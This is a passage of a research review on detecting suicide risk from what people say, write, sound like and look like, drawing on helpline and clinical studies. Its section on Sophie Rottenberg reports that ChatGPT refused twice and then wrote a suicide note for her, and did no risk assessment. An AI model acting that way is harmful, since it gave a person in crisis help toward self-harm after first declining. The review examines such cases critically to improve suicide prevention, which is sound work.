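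Denial is also common among people who do not go on to die by suicide. In *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, Obegi (2021) reviewed 22 studies to test the frequent claim that most people who die by suicide first deny suicidal thoughts. He separated people who had suicidal thoughts from those who attempted suicide and those who died. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) gives the figure for the first group. According to Obegi, patients also fear being accused of seeking attention.

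People can also take back what they disclosed earlier. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) had interviewers ring people whom counsellors had identified as suicidal when they phoned the Lifeline, on average 13 days after the call. Of the roughly 500 people they reached, 14 (about 3%) said they had not been suicidal when they called. The counsellors may have been mistaken, or the callers may have felt differently about the call two weeks later. The figure covers only people who had agreed to a follow-up call.

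Nearly all the evidence on denial before suicide concerns what patients said aloud to clinicians, who could restrict their freedom. They might have answered a stranger differently in writing. People who hide their thoughts from a doctor sometimes tell somebody else. Busch and colleagues cite an older study in which 33% of people who died by suicide had made direct threats in their last month, and 55% had made either direct threats or less direct remarks.

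### What Sophie Rottenberg wrote

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29, shows how much those accounts can differ. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with the chatbot, which her best friend found on her laptop months after she died. Rottenberg had moved in with her parents the previous autumn, and they knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, depressed. But her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal, according to her mother, Laura Reiley.

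She had told ChatGPT, in writing, that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. She had set it up to act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt that someone had shared on Reddit. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting 988. NPR could not establish whether she contacted 988. She also asked ChatGPT to write a suicide note. It refused twice and then wrote one, which she left for her parents.

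Rottenberg had stated the danger outright in these messages, so detecting it would not have required any subtlety. But no person was reading them, and the conversation did not follow up on what she wrote. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, including what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Reiley likewise points out that the chatbot never carried out a risk assessment. Therapists who reviewed chatbots' replies to crisis scenarios for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* similarly complained that the chatbots did not ask about intent, plans or means.

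Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in the people around her and might still be alive, but it is just as possible that she would have told nobody. The case is known only because she died and her mother, a journalist, chose to tell the story, so it can't show how often people confide in a chatbot and hide everything from their families. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in any given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million users OpenAI cites. The figure leaves out anyone who only hinted at planning or intent or didn't mention it, and it doesn't show how many of the 1.35 million had also told a person.

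### Scanning and asking

Software that scans messages without joining the conversation can use only what people happen to have written. It may pick up indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, such as hopelessness or a goodbye, but confirming them usually requires asking the person. For *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, researchers reviewed the medical notes of people in Sweden who had died by suicide and had received specialist care for physical illnesses. Only 24% had any mention of suicidality in those notes from their last two years, even counting a passing wish to be dead. A program that found every mention would still have found nothing explicit for the other 76%. About a third of the patients had contact with a doctor in that specialist care during their last month of life, mostly without any assessment of suicide risk, so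 nobody knows what many of them would have said if asked.

A service that asks can do better, though only if it asks everyone and people answer honestly. Suppose that 100 people with suicidal thoughts write to a service and 40 of them mention those thoughts unprompted. Scanning alone can find at most those 40. If a counsellor asks each of the other 60, and half of them deny it, another 30 come to light and the ceiling rises to 70. If counsellors ask only two-thirds of the 60, which is about how often they assessed risk in the Lifeline chats, it is 60. In general:

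ceiling = share who write it unprompted + (share who do not × share of those asked × share of those who answer truthfully)

Even a perfect reader could not exceed these figures. A model that recognises 90% of unprompted mentions would find 36 of the 100 people. If its developers tested it against labels that human readers had assigned from the same messages, they would still report a sensitivity of 90%, because the 60 people who wrote nothing about suicide would count as non-cases.

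Scanning posts and asking people directly work well together. *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention* describes how Live For Tomorrow, a New Zealand charity, used an algorithm to search Instagram for hashtags that suggested distress. Counsellors then wrote to the people who had posted them and offered to listen. A hashtag is poor evidence of suicidal thoughts, and some of the posts were surely jokes, but it only had to give a counsellor a reason to start a conversation. The approach still could not reach teenagers who posted nothing, and it depended on people answering the counsellors truthfully.

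A service that does both should record "nobody asked" separately from "asked, and said no". If nobody asked, the person still needs to be asked. A denial is somewhat more informative, but given the hospital studies, it should not lead a counsellor or model to discount other signs of danger.

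## What voice and face add to the words

Researchers have mostly used software to test how much a person's voice and face add to their words. They record people talking, turn the recordings into numbers, and test how well a model can use the voice, the face or the words to identify those at risk.

### What the software measures

Emotional disturbance can change how a person speaks, so software measures the pitch and loudness of the voice and how much each varies. It also measures jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. It estimates how long the vocal folds stay open in each vibration, because a longer opening makes a voice breathier. It also measures formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth, which shift with the position of the tongue and jaw. Many studies add mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which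 compactly describe the balance between low and high frequencies.

Programs that analyze faces go through a video frame by frame and score small muscle movements called action units, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. Some also track hand movements and how often a person looks away. Man, Au and colleagues note in *Identification of suicidal ideation in major depressive disorder* (2026) that depressed people's faces tend to be less expressive. Researchers hope that suicidal thoughts produce visible signs beyond those of depression.

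Studies of the voice have produced conflicting results, even on basic measures. In the research that Marie and colleagues reviewed, Saavedra and colleagues found more jitter among people at risk and a lower pitch when they read aloud, while Figueroa and colleagues found less jitter and a higher pitch among adolescents at risk. Sex may explain part of the conflict. Gerczuk and colleagues found that men at risk sounded more agitated and women at risk less expressive, so a model trained on men and women together could miss both effects.

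Depression changes the voice whether or not a person is suicidal, so a model that separates suicidal patients from healthy volunteers may have learned only to detect depression. Some models in the review were right only about 60% of the time when distinguishing people at risk from depressed people who were not at risk.

### Words against voice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* by studying only patients with major depressive disorder (MDD). The 248 patients, all at a psychiatric hospital in Beijing, each talked for about ten minutes in response to eight prompts on topics such as a recent happy event, a childhood memory and how they saw themselves. None of the prompts mentioned suicide. The team classed as high-risk the 92 patients who scored above set cut-offs on both a clinician's rating of suicidality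 and a self-report scale of suicidal thoughts.

A model that used 62 measures of the voice had an AUC of 0.604. A model that used 82 measures of the words, such as the share of adverbs, the sentence structure and the number of happy words, had an AUC of 0.687. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.022 to 0.186), so the voice could be slightly better or the words much better. The result also depended on the definition of high risk, because when the team defined it by the self-report scale alone, every model that used a single kind of evidence had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.62. Even the model that used words was not very useful by itself. At its chosen threshold, it found 72% of the high-risk patients but also flagged 47% of the others.

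The patients had also filled in a questionnaire about their depressive symptoms, from which the team removed the question on suicide. The questionnaire alone had an AUC of 0.625, and adding the words raised this to 0.745, a clear improvement. The way patients talked about ordinary things carried information that their symptom scores did not. However, the combination scored only 0.058 higher than the words alone, a difference that could be chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. Four weeks later, 55 patients who were still depressed enough to qualify repeated the interview. The combined model scored 0.774 against their new ratings, with a wide interval from 0.607 to 0.918.

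Liu and colleagues did not test voice and words together, so their results don't show how much hearing a person's voice adds to knowing their words. The ratings also put the voice at a disadvantage, because they depend on what patients were willing to report. If a patient hid suicidal thoughts from both the clinician and the questionnaire, but the voice model flagged the patient, the study would count that as a false alarm, even though catching such patients is the main reason to analyse the voice.

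*Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* tested voice and words together, using 588 short recordings that 124 veterans with Gulf War illness made about their health. A recording counted as suicidal if the veteran reported any recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The best AUC was 0.78 for voice, 0.74 for words and 0.80 for both. These differences are no bigger than the variation between test splits of the data, and for some types of model the combination was no better than voice alone. The recordings averaged only 71 words, which left little language to analyze.

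An early preprint from the same project had much weaker results. *A Machine Learning Approach to Detect Suicidal Ideation in US Veterans* (Sourirajan, 2020) used 515 recordings from 94 veterans and reported best AUCs of 0.64 for voice and 0.65 for words. The final paper used more recordings and about twice as many voice measures, which may account for some of the improvement. But the team also tried several feature sets and minimum recording lengths and then reported the best results, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Voice did about as well as words in the preprint and slightly better in the final paper, so the project is weak evidence that either is better.

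Other comparisons show that words add a lot to the voice. In a study of 379 patients by Pestian and colleagues, included in the review by Marie and colleagues, adding words to the voice raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.87 according to the review's table, or from 0.79 to 0.92 according to its text. In a study of 90 people by Shah and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.72. The review gives no figure for words alone in either study, so it doesn't show how much the voice would add to the words, which is the comparison that matters for a text service.

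Accuracy often falls when a model is tested on new people. For the SpeechWellness Challenge, organisers gave competing teams recordings of 600 Chinese adolescents, half of whom were at risk according to a standard clinical interview, and withheld the labels for 100 of them. *Suicide Risk Assessment Using Multimodal Speech Features* (Marie, Maoudj and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's three entries, all of which combined voice and words. Their accuracy was between 63% and 70% on the adolescents used to develop the models, but 45%, 53% and 56% on the 100 with hidden labels, where guessing would give 50%. The two better entries included extra measures of the voice, but they also differed from the weakest in other ways, and with only 100 people even 56% could easily be luck.

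*Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* looked at the voice alone. The researchers began with 525 suicide-related calls to a hotline in north-west China. Raters judged each caller's risk from what the caller said about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. The researchers kept 164 calls in which the risk was clear and extracted 273 clips, averaging about six seconds, in which callers talked about suicide. With standard voice measures, the best model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. With 50 measures selected from 6,373, it was right 75% of the time and missed 24% of the high-risk clips.

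The second model had no access to the words, so it did detect something in the voice. But the raters had judged each caller's risk from the words, so the model could at most reproduce a judgement that a transcript would have supported. The team left out 361 calls, including those in which the caller's words were too unclear to judge, where a counsellor would most need help from the voice.

Iyer and colleagues reported far higher AUCs, 0.97 and 0.985, from the voices of helpline callers. The hotline researchers criticise one of these studies for treating short fragments of speech as independent and for not testing the model on a separate set of calls. If fragments of the same call appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the speaker.

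### Faces, including the clinician's

Man and colleagues asked 99 depressed patients in Hong Kong to film themselves four times a day for a week, saying how they felt and what they had been doing. In an interview beforehand, 38 of them had reported at least a feeling that life was not worth living. These 38 smiled less, with an average score for raised lip corners of about 10, compared with 17 for the other patients, and their scores varied less over the day. Other facial movements, including lowering the brow, did not differ significantly between the groups.

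The best model that combined faces, voices, words and questionnaires had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best model that used only questionnaires and demographic details. The gain is uncertain because the team had 1,009 features and only 99 patients. The main results don't separate the contributions of face, voice and words, so the gain might come entirely from what patients said. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how a week of video diaries compares with asking patients about suicidal thoughts.

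Two smaller studies in the review by Marie and colleagues come closer to isolating what the face adds, though the review is again inconsistent about the figures. When Shah and colleagues added video to voice and words, the AUC went from 0.72 to either 0.74 or 0.67. Cohen and colleagues studied 68 people and got an AUC of 0.62 from the face alone and 0.76 from face, voice and words together. The review also gives an AUC of 0.65, labelled as words alone in its table and voice alone in its text. If the table is right, adding voice and face to the words raised the AUC by 0.11, which would be the best evidence here that a text service misses useful information.

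Gratch and colleagues argue that the clinician's face may also carry information. They compared their study with an earlier emergency-room study by Archinard, Haynal-Reymond and Heller (2000). Their findings broadly support that study, but theirs is not a close replication because it followed a small group of young adults interviewed over video, not emergency patients.

It is also unclear how much of this a text service loses. A clinician may frown at a patient's expression or words, and a counsellor reading a chat may frown at the same words. To find out, researchers would have to film counsellors while they type.

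### The Beijing hotline

To learn whether a caller's voice reveals what the caller hides, researchers need to know what happened to the caller afterwards. A psychological support hotline in Beijing calls people back over the following year to ask whether they have attempted suicide. If it can't reach a caller, it asks the family. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares speech with text using recordings of these calls, which lasted about an hour on average.

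For the speech models, the researchers cut each call into 30-second pieces and converted each piece into numbers with Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. They then trained five kinds of neural network on data from 985 callers whose outcomes were known. For the text, they transcribed the calls with Whisper and used a small language model to summarise each transcript in stages. They then used GPT-4 to assess each caller's risk from the summaries, either with no examples or with examples from six other callers.

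Operators had also scored callers from 0 to 16 during the calls, based on suicidal thoughts and plans, depression, hopelessness, past attempts and other risk factors. A score of 8 or more counted as high risk.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by F1, a single figure that is high only when sensitivity and PPV are both high:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

They multiplied it by 100, so a perfect score is 100.

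| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' scale | 60% | 41% | 41% | 49 |
| Best speech model | 85% | 54% | 59% | 69 |
| GPT-4 on text, no examples | 45% | 96% | 90% | 60 |
| GPT-4 on text, with examples | 90% | 62% | 64% | 75 |
| GPT-4 with examples, plus the scale | 87% | 73% | 68% | 76 |

The test group had only 46 callers, 20 of whom later carried out a suicidal act. The best text-only method found 18 of the 20 and raised 10 false alarms, while the best speech model found 17 and raised 12. That difference of three callers accounts for the gap between their F1 scores, 75 for text and 69 for speech, and the 95% intervals largely overlap (59 to 87 for text, 53 to 82 for speech). Giving GPT-4 some examples changed its F1 by 15 points, more than twice that gap.

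F1 is also easy to misread when the groups are nearly equal in size. Flagging all 46 callers would find every true case with a PPV of 43%, for an F1 of 61. That is higher than the score for GPT-4 without examples, which raised only one false alarm. Across the hotline, 8.4% of callers had a confirmed suicidal act within the year, compared with 43% in this sample. At the hotline's rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV of the best text-only method would fall from 64% to about 18%.

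The operators' low score is not a fair measure of what a trained listener can do. Its specificity of 40.9% is impossible with 26 non-cases but matches 9 out of 22, and the other figures also fit if the scale was scored on 37 callers instead of 46. The figures in the last row of the table also fit 37 callers, so its one-point lead over text alone compares different groups of people.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts*, tested the same scale on 310 callers to the same hotline, half of whom later had a suicidal act. In this larger test, the operators' scale had an F1 of 69 and the best speech model 71, not much better than the 67 that flagging every caller would have given. The scale's score rose by 20 points between the two tests, so differences of 6 points in the smaller one mean very little.

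The speech models probably used words as well as tone. Whisper's developers trained it to turn speech into text, so the numbers it produces contain information about what the caller said. The passages that Song and colleagues' model weighted most heavily included talk of suicide plans and past attempts, along with some sobbing and sighing. Chen and colleagues in effect compared a full recording with a summary of its words, and the models that used the recording did no better, even though it contained more information. The tone of voice may have added little, or networks trained on about a thousand calls may have been worse than GPT-4 at understanding what callers said. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might get more from the same transcripts.

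Hearing a caller's voice does not guarantee a better judgement of risk, as two cases from Chen and colleagues show. A 13-year-old girl sounded helpless and disappointed with life but did not say she intended to die. Both the operator who spoke to her and GPT-4, which had only a summary, rated her risk as low to moderate, and she later attempted suicide. A 24-year-old man told the operator about a specific plan. He scored 6 on the operator's scale, below the cut-off for high risk, while GPT-4 gave him 10, and the follow-up recorded a suicidal act. His words contained the decisive evidence, but the scale gave it too little weight.

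### Transcripts are not typed messages

Nearly all the text in these comparisons is speech transcribed by people or software. People hesitate and repeat themselves when they speak. Someone typing to a helpline writes less, can revise the message, and may be franker or more guarded. Liu and colleagues' text model consistently relied on the share of interjections and colloquial particles, which people may use quite differently when typing. It also relied on a feature based on punctuation, which the patients had not chosen because they were speaking. A model trained on transcripts could do worse on chats, and chats might contain more or less evidence of danger than transcripts do.

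Software also uses a voice differently from a counsellor. A model may rely on tiny changes in the vibration of the vocal folds that nobody could consciously hear, while a counsellor notices more obvious things, such as crying, and can ask about them. A model's AUC for the voice, whether 0.60 or much higher, therefore doesn't show how much a counsellor gains from hearing a caller.

A better experiment would have people judge the same interviews in different forms. Researchers would film at least several hundred interviews and make a transcript, an audio recording and a video of each. They would assign these at random to trained raters who had never met the person interviewed, with several raters for each version and no rater judging the same interview twice. Each rater would judge separately whether the person had suicidal thoughts, whether the danger was imminent and how likely a later attempt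 was. The researchers would compare the ratings of later risk with whether the person attempted suicide over the following year. If raters who heard or saw the person did no better than those who read the transcript, the voice and face would have added nothing that a stranger could use.

The experiment would have to be large. If attempts were as common as suicidal acts were among the Beijing callers, about 84 of 1,000 people interviewed would later attempt suicide, which would be enough to measure an AUC of 0.70 to within roughly 0.06 in either direction. Participants would also need to be assigned at random to talk or type, because a transcript of speech can't substitute for a typed chat. Counsellors should be free to ask follow-up questions in the typed chats.

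None of the studies described here used this design. The 33 studies in the review by Marie and colleagues tested software or looked for statistical differences between voices, but the review selected studies that measured the voice, so it could have missed one in which people simply listened. Researchers could run part of the experiment without new interviews, because the Beijing hotline already has recordings and a year of follow-up for thousands of callers. They could give some raters the audio and others the transcripts.

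## How well models find crises in helpline chats and patients' messages

Researchers can train models directly on what people type to chat and text helplines, without transcribing speech. These models are fairly good at finding conversations in which someone talks about suicide, but much worse at identifying which suicidal people staff judge to be in danger within hours or days.

### Finding suicidal talk

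In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) trained and tested models on 17,654 chats from Sahar, an Israeli helpline. Volunteers had labelled 3,097 of them (17.5%) as containing suicidal ideation, and psychologists who re-read a sample mostly agreed with the labels. Because the other chats also came from people in distress, the models had to distinguish suicidal distress from other kinds, which is harder than distinguishing it from routine messages such as requests to move an appointment.

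The team built its best model on BERT, a type of language model that interprets each word using the words around it. The model encodes each message and then the sequence of messages, so it can use their order. It had an AUC of 0.92 and found 78% of the suicidal chats, and 69% of the chats it flagged were suicidal. In 1,000 chats with the same mix, about 175 would be suicidal, and the model would find 137 of them, miss 38 and wrongly flag 62 others. A simpler model only counted phrases from a lexicon of 20 psychological factors, such as hopelessness and loneliness. Its flags were correct about as often, but it found only 55% of the suicidal chats and had an AUC of 0.765.

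The neural network that Broadbent and colleagues tested on SafeUT, the Utah texting service, had a similar AUC (0.90) but found only 62% of the higher-risk conversations. Its task was a little different. Counsellors had rated each of 5,992 conversations as lower, moderate or high risk or as an emergency referral, and the researchers combined the last three into one "higher-risk" group, about 15% of the total. Some lower-risk conversations also touched on suicide.

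Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed. The counsellor, but not the model, had rated 32 of these as higher risk, and the reviewers agreed with the model on 15 of them. The model, but not the counsellor, had rated the other 33 as higher risk. The paper is inconsistent about how the reviewers rated these 33. Its table lists 13 as higher risk, but its text gives only 40% as lower risk, which would leave about 20 as higher risk. Either way, 20 of the 33 conversations included talk of suicide.

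Broadbent and colleagues conclude that the model may have learned real signs of risk despite inconsistent labels. That is plausible, but the review could only raise the model's score, because reviewers re-read only conversations on which the model and the counsellor disagreed. The review would have missed any suicidal texter whom both had overlooked. The model had found 56 of the about 88 higher-risk conversations in the test set, or 64%. Replacing the counsellors' verdicts with the reviewers' raises that figure to about 80%.

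Timing may explain some of the model's misses. In 20 of the 32 missed conversations, the person's concern was largely resolved by the end. The researchers plotted the model's risk score message by message for one of these conversations. The score rose while the person was distressed and fell as the talk turned casual, so it ended lower, whereas counsellors were supposed to rate the conversation as a whole. A service that wants alerts during a chat would do better to act on the highest score so far than on the latest one.

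The SafeUT model's input included the counsellor's messages as well as the texter's. A worried counsellor asks more about suicide and may start a safety plan, so the model could have learned partly from the counsellor's reaction. This is not a problem if the service uses the model to check its records afterwards, but it matters for triage, because a texter still waiting in the queue has had no reply for the model to use.

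Crisis Text Line used its model on the queue, where the software read only the opening messages. After the record evening of December 2017, the service reported that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations, and that it could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The service published them without a false alarm rate, which makes the 86% hard to judge, since a model that flags everyone finds 100%. Swaminathan and colleagues cite more complete figures from Xu and colleagues, who worked with an online counselling service and whose model found 87% of crises, with a PPV of 65%.

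### Telling imminent from general risk

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) used one model both to detect suicidal talk and to grade its severity. Their data were 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German service for young people. Three trained raters used the C-SSRS to sort the sessions into three groups: no suicidal thoughts; suicidal ideation, meaning a wish to be dead or general thoughts of killing oneself; and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers specific methods, intent, preparation and attempts.

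The model had an AUC of 0.96 for separating non-suicidal sessions from the rest, but 0.85 for ideation and 0.87 for advanced engagement. The researchers had copied sessions from the rarer groups until the test set grew from 337 to 420, which implies 140 entries in each group. Based on the published rates, the model classed only about four of the 280 suicidal entries as non-suicidal, but put about 84 (30%) in the wrong suicidal group. Ideation was slightly harder to identify than advanced engagement, probably because, as the middle category, it can be mistaken for either of the others.

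The krisenchat test was made easier for the model in some ways. The researchers left out sessions that were too short to judge or broke off early, and they replaced any non-suicidal session that turned out to involve severe self-harm, which removed some of the most confusing cases. Advanced engagement is also not the same as imminent risk, since someone may have had a method in mind for years without being close to using it.

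Levi-Belz and colleagues tested whether a model could identify imminent risk in 3,309 suicidal chats from Sahar. Staff had judged the risk imminent in 312 chats and general in the other 2,997. The model's AUC was only 0.688. It found 49% of the imminent-risk chats, and 47% of its flags were correct.

Part of the drop from 0.92 is due to the method. Levi-Belz and colleagues used logistic regression on counts of lexicon phrases, so their result is better compared with that of Grimland and colleagues' lexicon model, which had an AUC of 0.765 for finding suicidal chats. The gap is then about 0.08 instead of 0.23. A modern language model might do better on imminent risk too.

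The words that mark a chat as suicidal are also poor guides to urgency. In the analysis by Grimland and colleagues, hopelessness roughly doubled the odds that a chat was suicidal, and depressive symptoms raised them slightly. But among suicidal chats, Levi-Belz and colleagues found that talk of depressive symptoms, emotional pain or being a burden was associated with lower odds of imminent risk. People who describe long suffering are often at general rather than imminent risk, while those in immediate danger tend to write about what they are about to do. The strongest sign of imminent risk was a specific plan with intent, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

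That last finding is partly circular, because the "imminent" label records the staff's decision, during the same chat, to call in the authorities. When someone states a plan and an intention to carry it out, Sahar's procedures typically lead the volunteer to call the supervisor. A model that links plans with imminent risk has therefore learned about the helpline's rules as well as about suicide. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that suicidal ideation without a plan was also associated with imminent risk, although it does not usually lead to a rescue. Still, the AUC of 0.688 measures how well the model predicted what staff did after reading the same words. It can't show how well the model predicts suicide attempts, because nobody knows which of these people would have made one.

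The published accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Finding 49.2% of the 312 imminent chats means finding about 154. If 46.7% of flags were right, about 175 of the 2,997 general-risk chats (5.8%) were false alarms. The 49.2% and 5.8% rates are enough to calculate a minimum for the AUC.

Each threshold gives one such pair of rates. Plotted together, the pairs form a curve that runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, and the AUC is the area under it. If the curve is concave, meaning it has no dents, it cannot fall below the straight lines that join its two ends to any point on it. So:

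minimum AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false alarm rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.492 − 0.058) ÷ 2 = 0.717

The reported 0.688 is lower than this, possibly because the test set contained extra copies of imminent chats. Levi-Belz and colleagues say they copied these chats during training to give the model enough examples, but they don't state the mix in the test set. For the three figures to fit a concave curve, at least 17% of the test chats would have to be imminent, compared with 9.4% in the full dataset. In that case, the PPV at the helpline's real mix would be at most 31%, not 47%. A curve that isn't concave, or averaging over several test splits, could also explain the mismatch.

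In a real-world mix of 1,000 suicidal chats, about 94 would involve imminent risk, and the model would find 46 of them. Staff would also get about 53 false alarms if the PPV is 47%, but at least 105 if the test set oversampled imminent-risk chats, as the AUC suggests.

More recently, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, tried to predict which Crisis Text Line conversations would end with a request for emergency services. Their test set had 206 conversations that did and 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal desire but no plan, means or timeframe. They left out everyone in between, such as people who had a plan but whom the counsellor calmed. This made the task easier than Sahar's, and it excluded the people about whom a supervisor most needs a second opinion.

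Low and colleagues summarise accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Guessing gives a score equal to the prevalence. The model scored about 0.52 on the first 28 messages and 0.62 on the full conversation, and it did nearly as well with three-quarters of the conversation as with all of it. But the paper gives the prevalence as 9% in its text and 22% in its figure. The full-conversation score is about seven times the score from guessing if 9% is right, and about three times if 22% is right.

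The model relied most on mentions of means of suicide, mentions of substance use, and how much the texter wrote compared with the counsellor, followed by talk of the police and prison. Some of that talk may come from the part of the conversation where the counsellor was already arranging a rescue, in which case the model was detecting the decision instead of predicting it. This is less of a problem for the score after 28 messages, because counsellors usually decide on a rescue towards the end.

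These results may not carry over to other languages. Sahar answers in Hebrew and Arabic, but the published analysis covers only the Hebrew chats, according to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026). That paper presents what may be the first suicide-risk classifier for calls in Levantine Arabic.

### From a patient's message to a specialist

Most messages in a clinic's inbox have nothing to do with a crisis. Crisis Message Detector 1, which Swaminathan and colleagues built for Cerebral, narrows them down in three steps.

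The developers listed 275 words and phrases that are common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". The software first checks each message against this list, reducing words to their basic form so that "ran" and "running" both match "run". Only messages with a match go on to the next step.

The second step is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a message indicates a crisis. Its inputs are single words and phrases of up to five words, with more weight on those that are frequent in the message but rare in other messages. Training removes phrases that do not improve the prediction. The regression scores each message separately, so it cannot use what the patient wrote the day before.

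In the third step, a crisis specialist reads each flagged message and marks the flag as appropriate or not. The system stores these judgments, which the developers can use to measure accuracy and retrain the model.

The counts for October 2022, partly reconstructed from the published rates, show what each step did:

| Stage | Crises | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| All patients' messages | 533 or 557 | about 101,900 |
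| Messages with a listed term | 529 | 9,266 |
| Messages flagged for a specialist | about 516 | about 270 |

The reported specificity of 97% covers only the messages in the second row. Over the whole stream, specificity is about 99.7%, and Swaminathan and colleagues' daily figures, between 99.4% and 99.9%, confirm this. Out of some 3,300 messages a day, the specialists had about 25 flagged ones to read, of which about nine were false alarms.

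The first row is uncertain because the paper gives two different counts of the crises the filter missed. A table describing the messages shows 28 crises among those without a listed term, but the filter's accuracy figures and the review of the system's errors include only four. Each count is consistent with the figures around it, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The choice affects the system's sensitivity. The regression found 516 of the 529 crises that passed the filter, which is the 97.5% that the paper reports as its main result. That figure leaves out the crises the filter missed. If the filter missed four, the whole system found 516 of 533 crises, or 97%. If it missed 28, the system found 516 of 557, or just under 93%. Both are good results for a simple model, though neither count includes crises that staff also overlooked.

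The four missed messages in the error review were indirect. One mentioned an emergency room, and another expressed weariness with being alive. Developers can add such phrases to the list after each miss, but patients will keep expressing the same thing in new ways.

Low and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on word lists. They used a general-purpose psychological word list to train a model to recognise 13 kinds of problem in Crisis Text Line conversations, and it achieved a respectable average AUC of 0.82. But it recognised only 77% of the phrases that clinicians considered most typical of each problem. Phrases that are rare in the test conversations have little effect on the AUC, even if any reader would understand them at once. In a parallel test with problems discussed on Reddit, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, recognised 94% of the typical phrases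 without any special training. Swaminathan and colleagues suggested that large language models could reduce Cerebral's false alarms without missing more crises.

The developers also tested the system on patients aged 18 to 21, whose slang might have caused errors. It detected 98% of their crises, but there were only about 40, so the true figure could be as low as 87%.

### Why easy messages raise the AUC

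Cerebral's model had an AUC of 0.82 when its developers tested it on old messages and 0.98 during a month of live use. The two sets of messages were very different, so the higher AUC doesn't mean the model improved that much.

Because the AUC compares crises with non-crises in pairs, it depends on which non-crises are in the test. Suppose a model ranks a crisis above a thank-you note 99% of the time, but above a sad, ambiguous message only 70% of the time. If half the non-crises are of the ambiguous kind, the AUC is:

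0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.845

If only 5% of the messages are ambiguous, the same model has an AUC of about 0.98, but it still confuses ambiguous messages with crises just as often. Staff most need help with these ambiguous messages.

Swaminathan and colleagues give this as the main reason for their two results. Crises were so rare that a random sample of 596 old messages, all containing a listed term, included only 17. To find more, the team looked up patients who had reported a crisis and labelled the messages they had written in the seven days before. This added 606 messages, of which 365 were crises. The other 241 were not, but they came from people who were about to be in crisis, and many were probably bleak. The live month had far more routine messages.

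The explanation is right in principle but does not seem sufficient. The 241 difficult messages made up only 29% of the non-crises in the labelled set. In the live month, the regression had an AUC of 0.99 on messages that had passed the filter. If it had done as well on the ordinary messages in the old set, an overall AUC of 0.82 would require an AUC of about 0.41 on the difficult ones, which means it would have scored them above real crises more often than not.

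Other differences probably contributed. Nearly all the crises in the old set came from the same search through patients' earlier messages, and they may have been less explicit than those in the live month. The count for the live month included only crises that the model flagged or staff reported, so the subtlest may be missing. The developers also retrained the model before the launch on all 1,202 labelled messages, after using 721 of them to train the earlier version.

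They also tried to show that the share of crises mattered. They randomly removed non-crisis messages from the live month until crises made up about a third of the messages, as in the old set, and repeated this 100 times. The median AUC fell to 0.82, almost exactly the old result. But random removal should have left the AUC about the same, because a crisis message that scores higher than 98% of 100,000 harmless messages will also score higher than about 98% of any random thousand of them. Unlike the PPV, the AUC doesn't depend on the share of crises. Either the removal was not random or something else went wrong in the analysis, so the match with 0.82 is not evidence that the share of crises explains the gap.

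The published scores also conflict with the stated threshold for a flag, a probability of 0.01. The median score of the live non-crises was 0.019, so the system would have flagged more than half of them at that threshold. A quarter scored above 0.069, so the threshold in use must have been higher than that to reach 97% specificity among the messages that passed the filter, unless the published scores come from a different version of the model. A clinic that copied the 0.01 threshold could get far more false alarms than Cerebral did.

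Cerebral's system is also difficult to compare with others because the test messages differ. Bantilan and colleagues' alert model for online therapy had an AUC of 0.83 for separating risk-related content from other content. It counts words without regard to their order, and they developed it on 85,216 sentences from 1,864 patients. They had looked for patients whose therapists had responded with suicide-prevention steps, so many of the harmless sentences probably came from people in serious distress. A model with an AUC of 0.83 on such sentences could be better than one with 0.98 on messages that are mostly about appointments and prescriptions.

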